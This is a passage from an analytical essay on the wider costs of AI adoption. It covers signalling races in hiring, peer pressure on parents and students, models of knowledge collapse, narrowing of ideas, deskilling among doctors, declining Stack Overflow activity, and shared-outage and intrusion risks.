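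They also ran experiments in which people with experience in one field wrote pitches for a job in that field and for a job in another, with or without ChatGPT. Evaluators with hiring experience then judged who was an expert, knowing whether the candidates had access to AI. A parallel experiment used pitches for start-up companies. On average, access to AI reduced the evaluators' accuracy by 4–9%. But when the writers came from non-English-speaking countries, AI helped experts more than novices, and the evaluators' accuracy improved. A plausible explanation is that weak English had hidden the experts' knowledge.

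The participants were recruited online and were not real applicants. Cowgill called the study a proof of concept when he spoke to Benzell and Fradkin on a podcast also titled *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* He also suggested that AI may blur differences between candidates because many tests have a low ceiling. If most good candidates already score near the maximum, AI can only help the others catch up. A harder task, such as an open-ended analysis of a dataset, might let experts pull ahead.

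*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) uses an economic model to show that a signal can remain informative and still be part of a wasteful race. To illustrate, suppose an applicant gains 10 if the employer recognises them as able. Without AI, each unit of letter quality costs an able applicant 1 and a less able applicant 2. At 5 units, a less able applicant has nothing to gain from imitating, because the letter would cost them the full 10. Able applicants therefore write letters of that quality, at a cost of 5.

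Now suppose AI cuts the costs to 0.4 and 0.5 per unit. Imitation remains worthwhile up to 20 units, which cost the able applicant 8. Proving one's ability therefore costs more, even though each unit of quality costs much less. The cost of proof depends on the ratio between the two applicants' costs, which AI has brought closer to one. If AI had halved both costs, able applicants would have had to produce twice as much and would still have spent 5.

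AI companies can profit from such a race. In Vaccari's model, a company may improve its product for weaker applicants because stronger ones then have to buy more help to stand out. But the model assumes that a cover letter is useful only as a signal. This is reasonable for cover letters, but not for the analyst's reports, which clients use to make decisions.

The hiring research is therefore good evidence that one kind of signal has lost value. It doesn't show that AI integration in general is wasteful, because a system that only muddles hiring may be very useful on the job. Many American workers report time savings, which suggests that g is often well above zero.

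### Do people use AI because others do?

The best evidence of competitive pressure comes from a study of parents. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked 1,992 parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's education. Parents answered separately for cases where 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their area used AI. One in a hundred participants received either the subscription or money, depending on their answers, which gave all the parents a reason to answer honestly.

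In the main experiment, with 993 American parents, the average price rose by $1.83 for every 10 percentage points of use by other teenagers. As that use went from 20% to 80%, the price rose by about $11, or more than 60%. The applicants in the game gain 20 by integrating whether or not their rival does, but for these parents AI became more valuable as more teenagers used it. The pressure therefore seems to grow as the technology spreads.

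Half of the parents also read that high-school students with access to AI had later scored nearly 20% lower on a test without it. This made them much more pessimistic about AI's effect on thinking skills, but they offered almost exactly as much for the subscription as the other parents. But 57% of them would have preferred that no student used AI, compared with 44% of the others.

Bursztyn and colleagues ran a further experiment to test whether parents were treating the product's popularity as a sign of quality. Hearing about higher use did not significantly change how good parents thought the product was. In a smaller survey of 200 parents, a majority said they would not let their child use AI if other children didn't.

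This is strong evidence that some parents are in a race, but the race doesn't explain all of the demand. The figures imply that parents would pay roughly $18 even if only a fifth of other teenagers used AI. Only about a fifth of those who supported a ban while letting their own child use AI mentioned children falling behind, though that was the most common reason. The sample was also unusual, because about half of the people who tried to take part were excluded for failing a question about the payment rules. Wishing that no student used AI is also easier than supporting a real ban, which would have drawbacks and exceptions. In a 2026 YouGov poll of 2,000 American parents, which came closer to a real policy question, most supported a pause, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Parents support pausing AI in schools by 3 to 1*.

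The evidence from students is more mixed. *Lots of Students Use AI; Fewer Think It's Good for Their Education* (Williams, 2025) reports on a survey of nearly 420 students at Denison University in Ohio. Almost 80% used AI for coursework, but 55% agreed that this undermines the value of a college education. Williams concludes that students are stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, afraid of falling behind if they stop. That may be right, but students could give the same answers if they used AI simply because it was tempting, since people often do convenient things they disapprove of even without competition.

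*Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2025) found a motive for using AI that doesn't depend on competition. Most students at Middlebury College in Vermont (68.5%) thought AI improved their understanding of course material, while only 37.4% thought it improved their grades. They may be wrong about how much they learn, but if they used AI mainly to get ahead of their classmates, more of them would probably think it improved their grades.

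Students may also overestimate how many others use AI. The Hechinger Report describes a survey of 338 University of Chicago undergraduates in which 60% said they used AI tools, but 90% thought the average student did. Some were probably hiding their own use, but to the extent that the gap is real, students feel pressure to keep up with more AI users than there are, and accurate information might reduce that pressure. It would do less in Britain, where 94% of undergraduates use generative AI to help with assessed work, according to HEPI's *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (2026). Use is so common there that it hardly gives a student an advantage any more.

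Many workers worry about falling behind too. TechInformed reports that half of employees did in a global survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). Microsoft's *Aussie Workers Charge Ahead with AI, While Leadership Falls Behind* (2026) puts the figure at 68% among Australian AI users, though Microsoft benefits if people think they need AI. The worry may be realistic. Axios' *College AI use spikes* (2026) reports that the share of job interviews that included questions about AI rose from 11.6% to 42.6% in three years, according to 483 students at one business school. But workers who fear falling behind may not want a common limit, and the evidence that people want one is much stronger for parents than for workers.

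The waste is clearest where workers compete over AI use itself. Fortune (2026) reports that an employee at Meta built a leaderboard ranking about 85,000 colleagues by how many tokens they used (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). According to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*, some people left AI agents running for hours to raise their numbers. A software engineer at Microsoft told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that they inflated their use to avoid seeming to use too little. Here g is close to zero, and the company pays for the computing power. This race is unusually easy to end, because the company can stop counting tokens.

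Competition can also discourage people from helping each other. DORA's *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* mentions reports of developers who hid their best prompts and methods from colleagues to stay ahead. If the analyst did the same, the firm would lose some of the benefit that might have justified using the agent.

### Unequal access

In the two-applicant game, someone who can't afford AI gets 20 while their rival gets 70. Giving both access would make the result fair, at 40 each, but reduce the total from 90 to 80, because a second person would be paying for an advantage that cancels out. Fairness and efficiency therefore conflict when g is below 10, but not when it is above 10, since each new user then gains more directly than the integration costs. Subsidised access is easiest to defend for uses that help people learn or do their work, and hardest for uses that only help them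 outshine each other. In contests where AI only does the latter, such as exams or hiring rounds, limiting it for everyone might be fairer and cheaper, if the limit is enforceable.

Basic access has been fairly equal in the places researchers have studied. Among AI users at Middlebury in the winter of 2024–25, 88.1% used the free version of ChatGPT and 12.7% used the paid one, which typically cost $20 a month. Students with below-average grades were more likely to use AI at least a few times a month. On Freelancer.com, the letter-writing tool came with a membership that cost $8.95 a month, and people with access to it sent about 85% of all applications. The weakest writers gained the most from the tool, and the best writers improved 27% less.

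Competition between AI companies can lower prices further. In Vaccari's model, companies that offer the same technology charge no membership fee and only the cost of computing power. If the technology is expensive to develop, however, a single company may have the market to itself and charge more. A company whose model is clearly better than its rivals' may also charge more, at least until they catch up.

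Falling prices therefore narrow the gap most where a cheap model is good enough. Once free tools write excellent cover letters, a better model adds little, but the analyst's reports can keep improving. Suppose a free model's reports score 40 for quality and the best paid model's score 50, and a year later the scores are 70 and 90. Everybody has better help, but the gap has doubled. In a contest for clients or promotions, the gap may matter more than the improvement. The gap could grow further if the best results come from agents that work on a problem for hours, because they use far more computing power than a chatbot that drafts a letter.

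An employer or university can close some of this gap by buying the better model for everyone, though people also have to hear about it. Middlebury provided premium AI tools, but only 10% of its students knew they existed.

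## Does widespread reliance weaken shared knowledge?

If a firm bought the best agent for every analyst, its analysts would no longer compete for access, but they might all stop studying companies themselves. Every analyst draws on the profession's shared understanding of how companies succeed and fail, which nobody owns. That understanding could slowly go out of date even if each client got better advice this year.

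### How shared knowledge could collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, present a mathematical model of this worry. The danger in it does not come from unnoticed errors, as in Meng's model of cognitive debt, but from people sensibly accepting good advice. The argument runs as follows:

1. Good decisions need two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is useful to everyone, such as how bonds work or how a disease progresses. Context-specific knowledge concerns one case, such as a client's tolerance for risk or a patient's symptoms. The model assumes that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, because a doctor who sees the symptoms but misunderstands the disease can't treat it.
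2. Effort produces both kinds at once. An analyst who works out why one company's profits fell gets a private signal about that company, and also a faint public signal about companies in general. The community pools these public signals.
3. People choose how much effort to make for the sake of the private signal alone. One person's contribution to the pool is too small to benefit that person noticeably, so they ignore it.
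4. An AI agent gives each person a recommendation about their own case. They then gain less from working it out themselves, so they make less effort and produce fewer public signals.
5. The world keeps changing, so general knowledge goes out of date unless people renew it. As the stock shrinks, learning about one's own case also becomes less useful, and people reduce their effort again.

The stock of general knowledge, X, measures how precisely the community knows the general facts (one divided by the variance of its error). It changes from one period to the next as follows:

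next X = 1 / (1/(X + K) + Σ²)

K is the knowledge that people's effort adds, and Σ² is how much the world changes in one period. Suppose Σ² is 0.1 and the community starts with X at 4. If everyone stops learning, X falls to about 2.9 after one period and 0.8 after ten. If people add the same amount in every period, X settles at a level that depends on that amount:

| Knowledge added each period (K) | Level at which the stock settles (X) |
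|---|---|
| 2.67 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.11 | 1 |
| 0 | 0, after a long decline |

A small stock needs very little upkeep. Keeping X at 1 takes about 4% of the effort that keeps it at 4, so knowledge falls all the way to zero only if people cut their effort very sharply as the reward for it falls. The elasticity of effort, ε, is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. When X is close to zero, the reward is proportional to the square root of X, so effort is proportional to X to the power ε/2. The upkeep is proportional to X squared, so effort shrinks faster than the upkeep only if ε is greater than 4. At that elasticity, a 10% cut in the reward would reduce effort by about a third.

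If ε is below 4, a community that starts with any general knowledge settles at a single positive level of it, though more accurate AI lowers that level. If ε is above 4 and the AI's accuracy is below a certain threshold, a community that starts with enough general knowledge keeps a healthy stock, while one that starts with too little eventually loses it all. More accurate AI raises the amount a community needs to start with. Above the accuracy threshold, the stock falls to zero wherever it starts. Acemoglu and colleagues call this state knowledge collapse. People still receive accurate advice about their own cases, but they don't benefit from it.

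Under fairly mild conditions, welfare in the model first rises and then falls as the AI becomes more accurate, whether ε is above or below 4. The early gains are large because the advice is new. Later improvements add little because the advice is already good, while each further loss of general knowledge does more damage.

An elasticity above 4 would be far higher than the one economists usually estimate for the response of working hours to wages, which is well below 1, although people may give up optional study more readily than paid work. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that the model's central result depends on this number and that nobody has measured it. They expect it to vary a lot between fields. Licensing, liability and reputation give doctors and engineers reasons to keep learning even when a machine answers well, whereas someone who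 studies only to finish a task has no such reason.

The model's result also depends heavily on the assumption that advice is worthless without general knowledge, yet a patient can benefit from the right pill without knowing any pharmacology. One could reply that the AI itself needs general knowledge, which people have to renew. But then its advice should get worse as that knowledge shrinks, and the model holds the AI's accuracy fixed. Kallel and El Louadi think that falling accuracy in the most affected fields would be the strongest evidence that the mechanism is real. AI systems have kept improving so far, though this kind of damage could take many years to appear.

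### Capping accuracy and pooling knowledge

Because very accurate AI discourages learning in the model, Acemoglu and colleagues consider deliberately adding random noise to the AI's recommendations to make them less accurate. The best policy may have two phases. If general knowledge has already fallen too far, a temporary moratorium on the recommendations forces people to learn for themselves until that knowledge recovers. A permanent cap then holds accuracy at the best long-run level. For a very large community with an elasticity of 5, this level is about 83% of the accuracy at which knowledge collapses.

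The cap would be hard to introduce. Kallel and El Louadi observe that no developer wants to degrade its own product, and that countries could not easily check whether others were obeying an international limit. They think rules for particular professions would be more realistic. But under such a rule in medicine, a diagnostic system could miss a patient's tumour because the law required it to be less accurate. That patient would be seriously harmed so that other people might one day know more medicine. A regulator would need much better evidence to justify this than a model with an unmeasured elasticity.

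The other remedy is to find better ways to pool what people learn, such as public forums, professional networks and open repositories. In the model, better pooling always raises welfare. It makes each person's effort more useful to others, and the larger stock of shared knowledge gives everyone more reason to learn. It also doesn't require anyone to accept worse advice. But the returns diminish. In very large communities, each tenfold increase in the number of people who share knowledge raises the collapse threshold by only about the same amount.

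In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues compare AI systems that combine people's beliefs. In their model, systems trained on local or topic-specific data reliably improve learning, but replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one subject. If the same applies to investment, several specialised research tools might serve the profession better than one model that every firm uses.

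MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary of the first model, adds that other policies could reduce people's reliance on AI recommendations. Reducing reliance seems more promising than making the recommendations worse, because an agent that only checks finished ratings can be as accurate as possible.

### People who would keep learning

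Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model leaves out experienced people who devote themselves to preserving and passing on what they know. Everyone in the model lives for one period, has the same preferences and learns only to solve their own problem, whereas real generations overlap. Robbins compares these experienced people to grandmothers, who, according to research in evolutionary anthropology, helped human groups survive by providing for the young long after they could have children themselves. AI advice doesn't remove the experienced people's reason to work, because they don't work for the private benefit that it replaces.

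In the model, these people add a fixed amount to K, so the stock can no longer fall to zero. In the illustration, if dedicated teachers and researchers supplied 0.11 each period and everyone else stopped learning, X would settle at 1. The community would keep a quarter of its original stock with about 4% of the original effort. Acemoglu and colleagues mention that compulsory medical training sets a minimum level of learning, but they treat it as making effort less elastic, not as the work of a separate group.

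Robbins's objection gives a convincing reason to doubt that shared knowledge would collapse completely, but a weaker reason to doubt a long decline. A community with a quarter of its former knowledge would still be much worse off. The experts who preserve knowledge also have to be trained. A senior analyst learns to spot misleading accounts by spending years as a junior reading ordinary ones. If agents take over that work, a firm could have excellent mentors for twenty years and then very few. Robbins proposes paying senior practitioners to audit and correct AI systems. This would make good use of current experts, but training their successors would require a separate plan.

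### Can AI replace the missing knowledge?

In the basic model, AI discovers nothing general, an assumption that already looks out of date. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, an AI system whose protein structure predictions are available to every biologist. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls it "a milestone in the history of mathematics" and notes that mathematicians and AI models worked on it together.

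Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to allow for discoveries like these. If AI added 0.5 in each period of the earlier illustration, the stock would settle at 2 even if people did nothing. The stock then cannot collapse to zero, though more accurate advice still lowers it by discouraging effort. But the extension keeps AI's contribution constant while its advice improves, when in reality the same technical progress tends to improve both. Kallel and El Louadi argue that if AI's contribution grows fast enough, general knowledge could increase even as people make less effort.

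Mathematics may be the most favourable case for this argument. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to produce real novelty where a machine can check the answer, as it can for formal proofs. By contrast, an investment thesis may take ten years to prove wrong. Success in mathematics refutes the claim that AI can't produce general knowledge, but it is therefore weaker evidence that AI can keep an analyst's or a doctor's general knowledge up to date.

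Some leading mathematicians doubt that solved problems are the right thing to count. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The declaration came a week after AI had solved one of the subject's biggest open problems, according to *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026). The signatories call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution used to be a sign that somebody had found a new idea, which others would then discuss and simplify until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that large numbers of AI-generated solutions could disrupt the way mathematicians pass ideas to one another.

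Another Fields medallist, Gowers (2026), recalls in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* that he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He wrote out the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, took the differences between neighbours, and then kept taking differences of the results. The third round gives 6, 6, and he found that something similar happens with any power. He didn't prove the theorem, but when he later studied such sequences, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise. In the model's terms, his effort produced general knowledge as a by-product. A child who asked an AI for the proof would get it but might not gain that knowledge.

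Gowers still declined to sign. He thinks mathematicians have different motivations, and that many, including him, care mainly about solving problems and value understanding as a means to that end. The mathematician and Google DeepMind researcher Timothy Nguyen goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof takes up thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. Nguyen concludes that building on verified machine proofs expands what mathematicians can do. In the second response, M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results, but replies that universities have spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they publish.

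Nguyen is right that a verified theorem is shared knowledge, since anybody can build on it. But the medallists are concerned about whether there will be enough people to judge which theorems matter and explain them to students, and a growing library of proofs does not guarantee that. Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, expects something similar in economics, where fewer people may themselves know the subject's basic ideas. He finds this disturbing, but expects AI to bring enormous benefits to the science.

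### Do ideas become more alike?

Shared knowledge could also suffer if everyone keeps learning but learns the same things. Suppose a client reads five analysts and follows the majority. If each analyst is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. If all five instead adopt one agent that is wrong 10% of the time, each analyst is wrong half as often as before, but the client gets bad advice 10% of the time instead of 6%.

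The best-known early evidence of narrowing comes from fiction. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories. One group wrote unaided, another could see one story idea from an AI model, and a third could see up to five. Evaluators rated stories from the five-idea group about 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness than unaided stories. But stories from the one-idea group were about 11% more similar to each other than unaided stories were. Writers and readers of any single story benefited, but people who read many stories and wanted variety were worse off.

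*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues, concluded that different language models converge on similar ideas and that developers would have to change how they train the models. The researchers asked 25 models, 50 times each, to write a metaphor involving time. They reported that the answers formed just two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment, collecting 750 answers from 15 newer models. They found one dominant comparison for time and many rare ones, rather than two groups. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried.

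Their more important criticism is that *Artificial Hivemind* used the wrong baseline. Both teams scored how similar two answers were on a scale with a maximum of 1, and *Artificial Hivemind* treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Its baseline was answers to unrelated questions, which typically scored about 0.11. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same question typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Much of the apparent convergence therefore comes from answering the same question. This doesn't explain all of it, because the pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs expressing different ideas.

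Neither team collected answers from people, so it is hard to say how much the models differ from human writers. Comparing time to a river is a cliché for people too. Doshi and Hauser's experiment was smaller, but it is better evidence that AI reduces variety because it included a group that worked without AI.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, which is encouraging because any user can do it easily. But users may have little reason to, since a writer wants a good story and doesn't usually care whether a stranger has written a similar one. The loss of variety can therefore persist even when the remedy is easy.

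In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* later accepted, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI and found about 311,000. To measure the range of topics, they placed papers on a kind of map, with similar papers close together. They then compared the area covered by samples of papers that used AI with the area covered by samples of other papers.

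| Measure | Difference associated with AI use |
|---|---|
| Papers per scientist each year | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations per scientist each year | 4.84 times as many |
| Time until a junior scientist first leads a project | 1.37 years shorter |
| Junior scientists per team | 31% fewer |
| Range of topics covered | 4.63% narrower |
| Scientists' engagement with one another | 22% lower |

Papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 sub-fields. Popularity and funding priorities explained little of this. Research using AI clustered in areas where data was already plentiful, which is where the tools work best. This gives individual scientists a strong career advantage but leaves people who need answers to questions with little data, such as patients with a rare disease, worse off.

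The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers make up only 0.75% of the total, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. If AI lets scientists write extra papers on popular topics and nobody abandons the unpopular ones, the overall range doesn't shrink. The career figures may partly reflect who adopts AI, although the advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers. Most of the data predates chatbots, and the results for recent generative AI are preliminary. The fall in the number of junior scientists per team may be the more worrying result, because it affects who will be experienced enough to teach later.

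### Loss of skill

The clearest warning about lost skill comes from a study of doctors. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 examinations.

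Before the introduction of AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations. At that rate, about 60 fewer patients in every 1,000 unaided examinations would learn that they had such a growth. Patients bear nearly all of this harm, and they have no way of noticing it because nobody can tell them about a growth the doctor didn't see.

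The study was observational, so something else that changed over those months could explain part of the drop. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may have kept the skill but looked less carefully because they had become used to the machine's prompts. That would be easier to reverse, but just as bad for patients in the meantime.

Whether patients lose overall depends on how often the system is available, as with the surgeons who relied on AI. Randomised trials have generally found that doctors detect more adenomas while such systems are on. If the AI raised detection by 8 percentage points when it was on, and habitual use lowered it by 6 points when it was off, patients as a group would gain if it was on in more than about 43% of examinations.

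AI assistance can also leave people more skilled. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI tool that suggested replies. With the tool, agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average, and the less experienced agents gained the most. When the tool went down, agents who had been using it still performed better than they had before they got it, which suggests that they had learned from its suggestions. The suggestions probably showed them how the best agents handled problems, which is closer to training than to delegation.

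The design of an AI tool can greatly affect how much students learn with it. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey as they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints designed by teachers instead of full answers did 127% better in practice and about as well in the exam as those without AI. The harm from the ordinary chatbot fell on the students who used it, at least at first, and most of it was avoidable.

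Professional players of the board game Go have had superhuman AI to practise with for about a decade. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play improved markedly after such systems appeared, and players made more moves that nobody had tried before. This is the opposite of both deskilling and narrowing. But Go players have to compete without AI, so they have a strong reason to understand its moves rather than just copy them. The analyst doesn't have to work without AI unless the firm or a professional body requires it.

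### Fewer public answers

The most direct support for the model's claim that AI reduces public signals comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions in public. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares activity there after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 with activity on similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of the release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites.

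Experienced users also posted less, and the average quality of posts did not noticeably change, so the site seems to have lost valuable contributions as well as beginners' questions that someone had already answered. Losing only those questions would have mattered little. Acemoglu and colleagues report a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and wrote fewer articles on subjects that ChatGPT handles well.

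The knowledge may have moved rather than disappeared. Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers could be doing the same reasoning in private chats or on internal company pages, where researchers can't count it. But a solution in a private chat doesn't help a stranger with the same problem unless the AI company trains on the conversation. In that case the knowledge may survive, but a company controls access to what anyone could once read for free.

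The programmer who asks an AI usually loses nothing and probably gets an answer sooner. But everyone who would later have found the public answer loses it, including people who don't use AI. For common problems this loss may be small, since later readers can ask an AI too. It is larger for new problems, such as a bug in software released last week, because the AI has no earlier discussion to learn from and somebody has to work out the first answer.

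AI could also make it easier to share what people learn. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that an assistant could help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, or a programmer turn a quick fix into instructions that others can use. The analyst's agent could draft such a note in a minute. But someone would still have to check it and decide to publish it, and the analyst would get little of the benefit.

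## What risks to security and control fall on others?

Programmers who take their questions to an AI service instead of a public website come to depend on that service. If it stops working, they all lose its help at once, and the people waiting for their software may wait longer. This kind of security externality can arise even if every user consented and the service is fairly reliable.

### Many people on one system

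Suppose a thousand hospital staff each rely on an AI assistant that has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the assistants fail independently, about ten fail on a typical day, and the chance that more than 25 fail is well under one in 10,000. If they all use one system with the same 1% chance of failing, nothing fails on most days, but about once every hundred days all thousand assistants fail together. As with the shared mistakes in Sandberg's argument, the average is the same in both cases, here ten failures a day.

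Now suppose that colleagues can cover for up to 30 people whose assistants have failed. With independent systems, the hospital almost never runs out of cover. With a shared system, 970 people have no cover on a day when it fails, or 9.7 a day on average, and patients regularly go without care. Electricity grids have a similar problem. Their operators keep enough spare capacity to replace a large power station that suddenly stops, but not dozens at once, and a big shortfall can black out people who have never used AI.

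A shared system could be more reliable than separate ones, because a large company can afford better engineers. But even if it failed on only 0.1% of days, the hospital would have nearly one person a day without cover on average, compared with practically none under independent systems.

Sharing one assistant is safer when a task needs everybody's assistant to work at once. If a prescription has to pass through ten people and each assistant works on 99% of days, ten independent assistants all work on only about 90% of days, while a shared one works on 99%. Common-mode failure, in which everyone's assistant fails together, is therefore most dangerous where people could otherwise have stood in for one another.

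A 1% risk of failure is plausible. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers of AI and related services from January 2025 to October 2026. OpenAI had 887 hours of disruptions that affected software developers and lasted between an hour and a day, and Anthropic had 838, each roughly 5% of the period. Many incidents affect only some features or customers, so a typical user would have lost less time.

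A second vendor helps as a backup, but perhaps less than one would expect. When vendors gave a cause for these disruptions, they cited a fault at their cloud provider 27% of the time. If two vendors are each down 5% of the time and their outages are independent, both are down together for about 22 hours a year. If a quarter of each vendor's outages come from a cloud provider they share, this rises to about 120 hours. The true figure is very uncertain, because vendors gave no cause in 95% of their reports.

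### What outages and bans have done to work

Wu also measured what happens when these services fail, using public records from the Ethereum blockchain. Traders there write programs that automatically profit from price differences and other opportunities, and the blockchain records each program's release and its trades. On the day of an eight-hour AI disruption, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level. It was at 66% two days later and appeared to rebound the day after that, though the rebound was not statistically significant. Over the four days, releases were about 15% lower than they would have been without the disruption.

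The programs already running carried on during outages, with verified arbitrage trades at 99% of their usual number, because these programs have to act within seconds or less and can't wait for a language model in the cloud. The traders therefore depended on AI to build their tools but not to use them. At the investment firm, an outage would only delay the next version of a spreadsheet if the analyst's agent had just helped to build it. But if clients need a rating today that only the agent can produce, an outage would leave them without it.

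A larger experiment took place in Italy in spring 2023, when a ban cut off ChatGPT for four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by Kreitmeir and Raschky, found that Italian developers on the code-sharing site GitHub were less likely to release software in the first two business days of the ban, but their release rate quickly recovered. A later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found no systematic effect on the total output of experienced developers, and only small losses on routine tasks such as debugging.

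*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban over a longer period and found larger effects. It compared 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal, with the latter two countries as the comparison group, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced developers' output by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, knowledge-sharing activities such as reviewing others' code increased by 9.6%.

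The difference may be partly due to timing, since Kreitmeir and Raschky compared only the four days before the ban with the four days after, and software takes longer than that to write. But they also found that less experienced developers produced more and better work without ChatGPT, whereas Bonabi and colleagues found that these developers lost the most productivity. A few days without help might make beginners concentrate but a month might leave them stuck, though neither study tested this explanation.

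These losses are modest, and a country can cope with losing 6% of its developers' output for a month. It is also reassuring that the customer-support workers kept much of their improvement when their AI tool went down. But ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, so Italian developers had hardly had time to forget how to work without it. The results show what happens when people lose an assistant they use now and then, but they are much weaker evidence about people who have delegated whole tasks for years. There is reason to expect larger losses in that group, because the Polish doctors found fewer growths without AI.

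### Intrusion through one person's assistant

An outage takes a service away from its users, whereas an intrusion can harm people who never used it. Anyone who gains control of the analyst's agent may be able to read every file it can open, including those about colleagues and clients.

The risk to clients depends heavily on how much access each agent has. Suppose a firm has 50 analysts with 20 clients each, and each analyst's agent has an independent 1% chance per year of being taken over by an intruder. If each agent can open only its own analyst's files, the firm can expect intruders to reach the records of about ten clients a year. If every agent can open all 1,000 clients' files, there is a 39% chance each year that an intruder reaches all of them, so the expected number rises to about 395. This would also expose clients who chose an analyst without an agent.

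Broad access is a much clearer externality than the use of AI itself. An analyst whose agent can search the whole firm's records gets all of the added convenience and bears almost none of the risk. A firm can remove most of the danger by limiting what agents can access, without asking anyone to stop using them.

In August 2025, intruders stole digital keys belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies use to talk to potential customers, and used them to copy data from other software connected to Drift. Google's security researchers said the theft might have reached more than 700 organisations. One of them, the internet company Cloudflare, had to warn its own customers to treat any password they had sent it in a support request as compromised. Those customers had not chosen Drift, and most had probably never heard of it.

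Another worry is that an intruder could use a brain–computer interface to learn what someone is thinking. In 2012, the computer scientist Ivan Martinovic and colleagues tested whether signals from cheap consumer headsets could help someone guess private facts about the wearer, such as which bank they used or whether they knew a particular person. The signals reduced the uncertainty of a guess by about 15–40%. A 25% reduction would be like narrowing four equally likely banks down to about three. The headsets did leak private information, but this is far from reading the wearer's thoughts, and an ordinary email account would reveal much more.

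For now, brain–computer interfaces probably add little to the risk that other people already face from computers. Someone who took over the software behind an implant like Arbaugh's could move a cursor and perhaps act through his accounts, as they could by taking over his laptop. Stolen neural data would mostly reveal information about the wearer. The danger to others would grow if the devices controlled vehicles or weapons, or if a company went out of business and left thousands of working implants with nobody to fix newly discovered security flaws.

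Always-on wearables are a more immediate problem. A colleague who talks to someone wearing a recording device contributes to a stored record without agreeing to its terms, and may not know it exists. If an intruder copies the record, the colleague's words are exposed too, though only the wearer agreed to store them.

### Influence over many people at once

The company that controls a widely used assistant can affect its users' judgements without breaking into any system. In the bookshop experiment, changing a few of a chatbot's instructions made its users choose sponsored books more than twice as often. A company could make the same change for every user on the same day, which is another way a central authority can spread errors widely.

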